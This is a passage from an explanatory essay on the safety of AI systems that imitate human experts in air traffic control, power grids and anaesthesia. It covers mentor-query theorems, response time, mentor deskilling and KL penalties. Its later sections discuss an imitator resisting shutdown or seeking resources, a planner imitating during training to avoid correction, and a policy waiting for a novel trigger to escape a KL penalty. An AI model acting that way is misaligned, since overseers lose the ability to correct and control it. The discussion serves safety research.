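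Kosoy's proof requires finite numbers of situations and hypotheses. The bound on how often the machine delegates grows only with the fourth root of the planning horizon, so a horizon of a million steps contributes a factor of about 32. But the bound also grows with the number of hypotheses raised to the power 1.5. With 1,000 hypotheses, the two factors multiply to a million, so the bound no longer rules out delegating every decision.

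*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) removes the mentor and lets the machine abstain instead. The algorithm acts only in situations fairly close to familiar ones, and abstains if the evidence shows that acting does harm. Liaw and Plaut prove that if every situation is far from familiar ones, no method can guarantee good results, and the machine has to abstain throughout.

| | What the person must do | Main further assumption |
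|---|---|---|
| **Plaut and colleagues** | Answer when asked, and be as safe as the machine needs to be | Answers carry over between similar situations |
| **Cohen and Hutter** | Answer when asked | The true model is among those considered |
| **Kosoy** | Never do lasting damage, and sometimes choose the best action | A finite list of situations and hypotheses |
| **Liaw and Plaut** | Nothing | Doing nothing is always safe |

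### Time to take over

In the models with a mentor, nothing changes while the system waits for the mentor's answer. But in a control room, the system has to detect that a situation is unfamiliar and reach someone, who then has to understand the problem and act before the damage becomes irreversible.

| Event | Time available | Could a mentor help? |
|---|---|---|
| **Generators disconnecting in Spain, April 2025** | About 24 seconds | No |
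| **Conflict alert before the Washington collision** | 26 seconds | Only if already watching |
| **Blocked airway** | A few minutes | Only if in the room |
| **En-route conflict in the Singapore simulations** | 7–9 minutes on average | Yes, if on duty |
| **Grid overload that threatens a regional collapse** | Usually 15 minutes | Yes |

One mentor may also have to answer questions from several systems. Suppose ten systems each ask one question an hour at random times, and each answer takes three minutes. The mentor is then busy half the time, so about half the questions wait. With 20 systems, the mentor has no spare time and the queue keeps growing. In practice, questions would also arrive together, because a storm or a voltage problem makes the situation unfamiliar to every system at once.

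Abstaining while waiting for a mentor is rarely neutral in these jobs, because aircraft keep converging and an overloaded line keeps heating up. But earlier decisions can make waiting safe. The fail-safe clearances that NATS teaches do this for aircraft, the N-1 rule does it for the grid, and oxygen given before placing a breathing tube gives an anaesthetist more time. A safety argument may therefore assume that a mentor will answer in time only if the system keeps to actions that leave enough time for an answer. Engineers can test this by cutting off contact with the mentor at random moments in a simulator, much as Mallard's designers tested plans against lost radio contact.

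### A mentor worth asking

Plaut and colleagues measure the machine's regret relative to its mentor, so zero regret is little evidence of safety if the mentor is unsafe. They suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe.

The method also brings the mentor the hardest cases, because the system requests help when a situation is unlike those it has already encountered. Some of these cases will be new to the mentor too. A dispatcher asked for help during the Iberian voltage collapse would never have experienced one, and even fully qualified anaesthetists often missed critical steps in simulated crises. A mentor's record in routine work is therefore weak evidence of how well they would handle the cases a system would refer to them.

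Kosoy's advisor seems easier to find, since the advisor only has to be safe. But a single bad habit shared by the demonstrators breaks that assumption. Controllers at Washington National regularly relied on visual separation in traffic where it was dangerous, and a system that learned from them would have counted it as safe. Cohen and Hutter's guarantee has a similar gap, because it covers events that the agent causes, and their theorem explicitly allows the mentor to cause a disaster first.

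Plaut and colleagues also assume that the mentor follows a fixed rule from a class that a machine can learn. One measure of a class's complexity is its VC dimension, the size of the largest set of situations for which its rules can produce every combination of yes and no answers. The class "give a vasopressor if the pressure is below some level" has a VC dimension of 1 because, given two patients, no such rule treats only the one with higher pressure.

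A learner can fail even on this simple class if an opponent chooses each patient, because the opponent can always pick a pressure between the lowest one known to need no drug and the highest one known to need it. The theorem therefore requires either some randomness in the situations or a class that passes a stricter test. Randomness is a reasonable assumption in a hospital, where no one picks patients to confuse the learner, but it is less reasonable on a grid that someone might attack.

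People are less consistent than the model requires. The two controllers in the simulations near Singapore differed in which aircraft they tended to turn, so if they alternated as mentor, the mentor's choice would depend on who was on duty. The models of Kosoy and of Cohen and Hutter fit this better because they allow a mentor to choose at random.

### When a small difference reverses the right action

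The assumption of "local generalisation" is roughly that similar situations call for similar actions. More exactly, it limits the added risk of using the mentor's answer from one situation, s′, in another, s:

|μ(s, answer for s) − μ(s, answer for s′)| ≤ L × distance between s and s′

L is a fixed number that sets how fast the risk can grow. Because the condition compares risks, the answers themselves may differ completely.

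For example, two aircraft will collide if they fly at the same speed on tracks that cross at right angles and both are 40 miles from the crossing point. Turning one of them 30 degrees in either direction keeps them at least 14.6 miles apart. A controller might turn it left if it were slightly behind the other and right if it were slightly ahead, but near the boundary between these cases both turns are safe. Simple en-route conflicts therefore fit the assumption well when enough time is left.

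Low blood pressure fits this assumption badly, because two patients with identical readings can need different treatments. The distance between their records is zero, so the formula allows no added risk. The machine would not ask the expert, because the situation would look familiar. Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which the risk of cancer jumps once a spot on an X-ray exceeds 3 millimetres. They answer that a good description would place a spot of 3 millimetres far from one of 3.1. But to write such a description, engineers need to know where the right action changes, which is much of what they hoped to learn from the expert.

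The power grid falls between these cases. Two grid states may differ by a single line among thousands and still need different switching. In the Dutch experiments with a small simulated grid, a neural network trained to copy other programs matched their actions less than half as often when it faced an unfamiliar outage. But it still completed most simulated days, so many of its different actions were good enough.

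The proof also assumes that the machine measures these distances perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has. A safety argument that relies on the machine to ask for help therefore needs tests with situations that look ordinary but require unusual action, such as hidden bleeding.

### Changing equipment

An answer can also become unsafe after the mentor gives it. Cohen and Hutter warn that in a changing environment, an action the mentor once took in some state may no longer be safe there. For example, a hospital may buy infusion pumps that respond faster, or a solar park may change the flows on a nearby power line. If the system's inputs don't reflect the change, it can't distinguish the new situation from an old one and won't query the mentor.

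The simplest remedy is to log every equipment and software change and treat the affected answers as out of date. This requires more questions. For a task with one measurement, the formula gives about 32,000 questions in a million decisions. If an equipment change forces the machine to start again every 10,000 decisions, each period needs about 1,000 questions and the total rises to 100,000. Grid companies alter their networks constantly, so they would need to work out which answers a change affects instead of discarding every answer. Air traffic rules and common anaesthetic drugs change more slowly, but a new procedure or monitor raises the same problem.

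### Whether mentors keep their skill

As a machine takes over a task, the people who might correct it get less practice. Plaut and colleagues model the mentor's policy as fixed, however rarely the machine asks for help. But a real mentor's answers could get worse as the machine asks less often.

The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and AI software highlights possible growths. UCSF's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy* featured a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four centres in Poland. After the centres began using AI routinely, doctors working without it found adenomas, which can turn into cancer, in 22.4% of colonoscopies, down from 28.4% before, according to Sánchez's *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026). The doctors were experienced, each having performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The Hospitalist,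 a medical news outlet.

The study compared periods before and after the change, so something else may have caused the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, made this point in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). Sánchez also treats the finding as a signal that needs confirmation.

Later work has not confirmed it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

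| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experienced doctors** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| **Less experienced doctors** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change between the first and last periods in either the less experienced or the experienced group. However, the 95% confidence interval for the experienced doctors is compatible with a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the drop in Poland. They also used the AI for only a few months, and some of the less experienced doctors performed fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last period.

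Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better on quality measures than those who had trained without it. But they looked back at the records of only six doctors.

In all these studies, doctors still held the instrument and examined every image. An operator who watches the Swissgrid Optimizer make nearly all the purchases gets much less practice, so their skill could fade faster. The colonoscopy studies also don't measure how quickly dispatchers, controllers or anaesthetists lose skills they rarely use. A safety argument should therefore not assume that mentors stay competent. Operators could do some of the work by hand each month, rehearse emergencies in a simulator and take regular tests without the machine. If their scores fell, the system would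 have to be allowed to do less on its own.

The system should ask the mentor "What would you do?" before it reveals its own answer, which matches the mentor's role in the theorems. A mentor who sees the system's proposal first may simply agree with it. Sánchez cites experiments in which doctors' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestion was wrong, and even doctors trained to use AI were misled.

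### Would a very capable imitator be safe?

The dangers discussed so far are that a system copies people badly or asks for help too late. Researchers also disagree about the dangers of systems that are far more capable than an infusion controller and might imitate people across almost any task. Some fear that such a system could acquire its own aims and pursue them against human interests.

Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. A system that seized control and let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a person and easy to distinguish from one. Training pushes an imitator towards behaviour indistinguishable from a person's, so this outcome becomes less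 likely as the imitator improves.

In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, Krueger (2019) gave a reason to doubt that training AI to imitate people is safe. People's decisions come partly from planning, so a flexible system that learns to predict them should learn a similar planning process, though probably not exactly the same one. For example, a dispatcher plans for this shift and the next few days, but the system might learn a simpler version with no time limit. It might then seek resources or resist being switched off, because both help with almost any long-term goal. Krueger was unsure how serious this is. He noted that small errors in copying people may be harmless, and that designers could choose kinds of models that are unlikely to plan.

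Cohen and Hutter reply that a system clever enough to take over the world should also be able to tell human planning from unlimited planning. People stop when a result is good enough, and the training records contain many examples of this. A model that planned without limit would predict those records badly, so training would correct it.

The best answer on Krueger's side is that a network might learn to plan in general before it learns the limits that people put on their planning, and it could be dangerous in between. This matters less during training with plain behavioural cloning, because the network only predicts recorded actions and controls nothing. It matters more if engineers deploy the system too early or use DAgger, in which a half-trained policy acts. Records of ordinary work may also contain few situations where unlimited planning and human planning would lead to different actions.

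A related worry is that a planner inside the system could imitate people during training to avoid correction, then pursue its own goal once the system is in use. Cohen and Hutter give two reasons to doubt this. First, the planner would have to predict that its world continues after training, although its task doesn't require that prediction. Second, the planner would be useful during training only by letting the part that imitates people do its work. Something much simpler could do that, so training should gradually remove the planner. They concede that the second reason is not conclusive and depends on how engineers build the network.

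Cohen and Hutter have the stronger case for systems that only imitate, because their opponents have to explain why training would favour a worse prediction. But they compare the system with one person in situations people have faced, so their argument applies less well to thousands of fast copies working together, which no record of human behaviour describes. A system can also be unsafe at work without threatening humanity. For example, a perfect imitation of a Washington controller could approve visual separation when it should not.

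### When reinforcement learning follows imitation

Developers often train an imitator first and then apply reinforcement learning. The resulting system is no longer trained only to match people, so its safety can no longer rest on the argument that a dangerous system would be a bad imitation. Cohen and Hutter regard capable systems that plan over long periods to maximise reward as a serious danger, and they urge regulators to treat imitators differently from such systems.

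To limit the change, developers usually penalise the new policy for moving away from the imitator. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which for a policy π and an imitator β is the average, over the actions π takes, of

log(π(action) / β(action))

If π always takes an action that β gives a probability of one half, the penalty is 0.7. If β gives the action a probability of one in a million, the penalty is 13.8. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) wrote in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that all leading language models at the time used this approach.

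They also showed why it can fail. In a new situation, a good imitator's predictions of what a person would do are uncertain, so it gives some probability even to actions that no person would take. If it gives a disastrous action a probability of 1 in 1,000, the penalty for a policy that always takes that action is 6.9, which a large enough reward can outweigh. The penalty would be infinite if it were measured against the person, who would never take the action. Keeping a policy close to an imitator therefore does not ensure that it stays close to the person.

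The system could wait for an event that has never happened before, such as the first day on which demand passes some round number, and then switch to a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward. Cohen and colleagues proved that the penalty for this depends mainly on how short a description of the event and the goal can be. More demonstrations help extremely slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. The theorem concerns an idealised imitator, but when the researchers applied reinforcement learning to a real language model, it exploited the same kind of uncertainty, with bad but not catastrophic results.

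The propofol system that Cai and colleagues trained uses a simpler form of the same safeguard, a penalty for departing from its estimate of the anaesthetist's dose. A dosing network has no obvious way to plan around this penalty, but its estimate is a guess when the patient is unlike any in the records.

Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain. It would not give a disastrous action a small probability just because it lacked evidence, so reinforcement learning would have less to exploit. In theory this avoids the problem, but the ideal version needs too much computation to build. It would also need a person who can answer in time and knows what to do, even when the situation is new to everyone. Developers who add reinforcement learning to an imitator therefore need a new safety argument, even if the penalty indicates that the change is small.
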